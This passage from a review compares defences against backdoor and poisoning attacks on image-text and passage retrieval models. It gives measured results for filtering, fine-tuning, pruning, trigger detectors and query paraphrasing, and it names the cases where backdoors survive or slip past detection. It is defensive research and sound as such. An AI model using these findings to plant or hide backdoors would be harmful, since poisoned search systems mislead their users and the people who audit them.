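SafeCLIP helped most in all three cases, but the attack was still useful to the attacker. The first row covers only 24 photographs, so each one accounts for about four percentage points. SafeCLIP's 64.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of photographs, so it may be a misprint or an average of several runs.

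Counting only the searches that rank a boat first makes some defences look better than they are. Under RoCLIP, a boat came first for 48.2% of captions with the word trigger but reached the top ten for 97.7%, so the defence often moved the attacker's image down a few places without removing it from the top ten. Under SafeCLIP, a boat reached the top ten 67.7% of the time.

On YFCC, SafeCLIP again did best, lowering first-place success from 70.6% to 23.5% for the word trigger and from 79.1% to 41.5% for the sentence trigger. CleanCLIP lowered these rates to 58.2% and 56.5% respectively. Bansal and colleagues had tested CleanCLIP only on image triggers, so its earlier success was a poor predictor of how it would handle text triggers.

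Yao and colleagues propose checking whether each detail in a caption, including the background, appears in the image. They also suggest using a language model to look for small inconsistencies in the text. They don't report tests of either idea.

### Repairing or inspecting a downloaded model

An owner who has downloaded a DarkHash model can't repair it by cleaning the training set. Zhou and colleagues tested several ways to remove or detect the backdoor. Unlike much of the evidence on CleanCLIP, these tests measured image search.

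They report that fine-tuning on clean images from Pascal VOC did not remove the backdoor from any of five network architectures. *Pruning*, which deletes some of the model's parameters, removed it only by badly damaging the model. These are the results for HashNet on a ResNet50 network.

| Parameters removed | Ordinary precision | t-MAP for triggered queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 90.3% |
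| 50% | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 49.4% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 30.5% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 22.2% | 6.9% |

Knowing where the attacker had altered the model did little to help the defender. Pruning 70% of the last layer left ordinary precision at 32.2% and t-MAP at 13.3%, almost the same as the values in the table.

Neural Cleanse tries to find the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give that label to any image. If one label's patch is unusually small, the model may have a backdoor. The DarkHash models stayed below the method's alarm threshold on all four datasets.

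STRIP overlays other images on a query and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. A strong trigger can keep the answer the same, while an ordinary photograph's label usually becomes uncertain. On DarkHash, triggered and ordinary queries gave similar results. A third detector, SentiNet, looks for small regions that strongly influence the model's output, but it often missed the patch.

All three detectors were designed for classifiers, whereas a hashing model produces a code, so these failures are not very surprising. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no defence had been designed specifically for deep hashing. A version of Neural Cleanse for search could look for a small patch that gives many unrelated images nearly the same code, which is the effect DarkHash is designed to produce. A detector can rate a model as cleaner after a repair even though the backdoor still works, so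 repaired models also need testing on triggered queries.

If the original publisher is trustworthy, checking that the downloaded file is identical to the publisher's would stop DarkHash with almost no effort. This check wouldn't help if the publisher had trained the model on poisoned data.

### Changing the query

Compression, which some search services apply to uploaded images, did not stop PADHASH, and neither did added noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack worked about as well on compressed or noisy copies of the target photograph as on the original, because the attacker's fine pixel changes are in the training images.

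Paraphrasing the query worked much better against the grammar backdoor. The table gives Long and colleagues' results for their smaller collection of 210,000 passages.

| Query | Planted passage in top 5 | Planted passage in top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 6.59% | 15.26% |
| With errors, then paraphrased | 0.10% | 1.33% |
| Originally without errors | 0.15% | 1.43% |

Long and colleagues call paraphrasing queries impractical because developers would have to anticipate the attack, and because paraphrasing can change what a query means. The first objection is weaker, since a system's owner doesn't need to know that grammar is the trigger to benefit from paraphrasing, and might already rewrite queries for other reasons. But each search would need an extra call to a language model, and Long and colleagues don't report how often the paraphrased queries found the right passage.

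Paraphrasing would probably not stop Clop and Teglia's attack, because it keeps the topic of the question.

Filtering the collection failed to catch the planted passages. Long and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure how likely the text of each passage was. The planted passages scored much like ordinary ones, although the same measure easily detected the gibberish that Zhong and colleagues' attack produces. The lengths of the embeddings didn't distinguish planted passages from ordinary ones either.

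Long and colleagues tested defences on the queries and the collection, but not on the training set, where a fifth of the pairs contained deliberate errors. Correcting the grammar of those pairs once, before training, might prevent the backdoor with less computation than paraphrasing every query.

### The defences compared

In the table, "success" means whatever each study counted as a successful attack, so the figures in different rows are not directly comparable.

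| Defence | Attack | Tested on search? | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing mismatched pairs | Wrong captions | Yes | Success 93.6% → 1.6% | A clean checking model, and probably some lost correct pairs |
| Clustering or nearest-neighbour checks | PADHASH | Proposed only | Unknown | Possible loss of unusual clean images |
| Spectral signatures | Code triggers | No, code summaries | Success 100% → between 0% and 99% at the best settings | Discarding suspicious examples and retraining |
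| Random changes to training images | PADHASH | Proposed only | Unknown | Loss of image detail |
| Leaving out near misses | Grammar errors | Yes | Success 12.5% → 3.5% | Right passage in top five: 59.7% → 51.1% |
| Bagging | PADHASH | Proposed only | Guarantee covers a classifier's vote, not a ranked list | Many models, each trained on little data |
| RoCLIP | Text triggers | Yes | First place: 92.7% → 48.2% (word), 98.7% → 91.2% (sentence) | Training images on captions other than their own |
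| SafeCLIP | Text triggers | Yes | First place: 92.7% → 29.7% (word), 98.7% → 61.0% (sentence) | Extra training stages |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Wrong captions | Yes | Success 93.6% → 3.2% in 50 steps | About 6,400 clean pairs |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Image patch | No, classification | Success 99.9% → 99.8% | 100,000 clean pairs |
| CleanCLIP | Image triggers | No, classification | Success 84–99.9% → 0.1–11.1% | 100,000 clean pairs |
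| CleanCLIP | Text triggers | Yes | First place: 92.7% → 90.7% (word), 98.7% → 86.6% (sentence) | 100,000 clean pairs |
| Pruning 60% of parameters | DarkHash | Yes | t-MAP 90.3% → 52.5% | Ordinary precision: 65.3% → 49.4% |
| Neural Cleanse and STRIP | DarkHash | Yes | Backdoor not detected | Extra computation |
| Noise or compression of the query | PADHASH | Yes | Success 69–76% → 65–81% | Slight loss of image quality |
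| Paraphrasing the query | Grammar errors | Yes | Success 6.6% → 0.1% | A language-model call per search, and possible changes of meaning |
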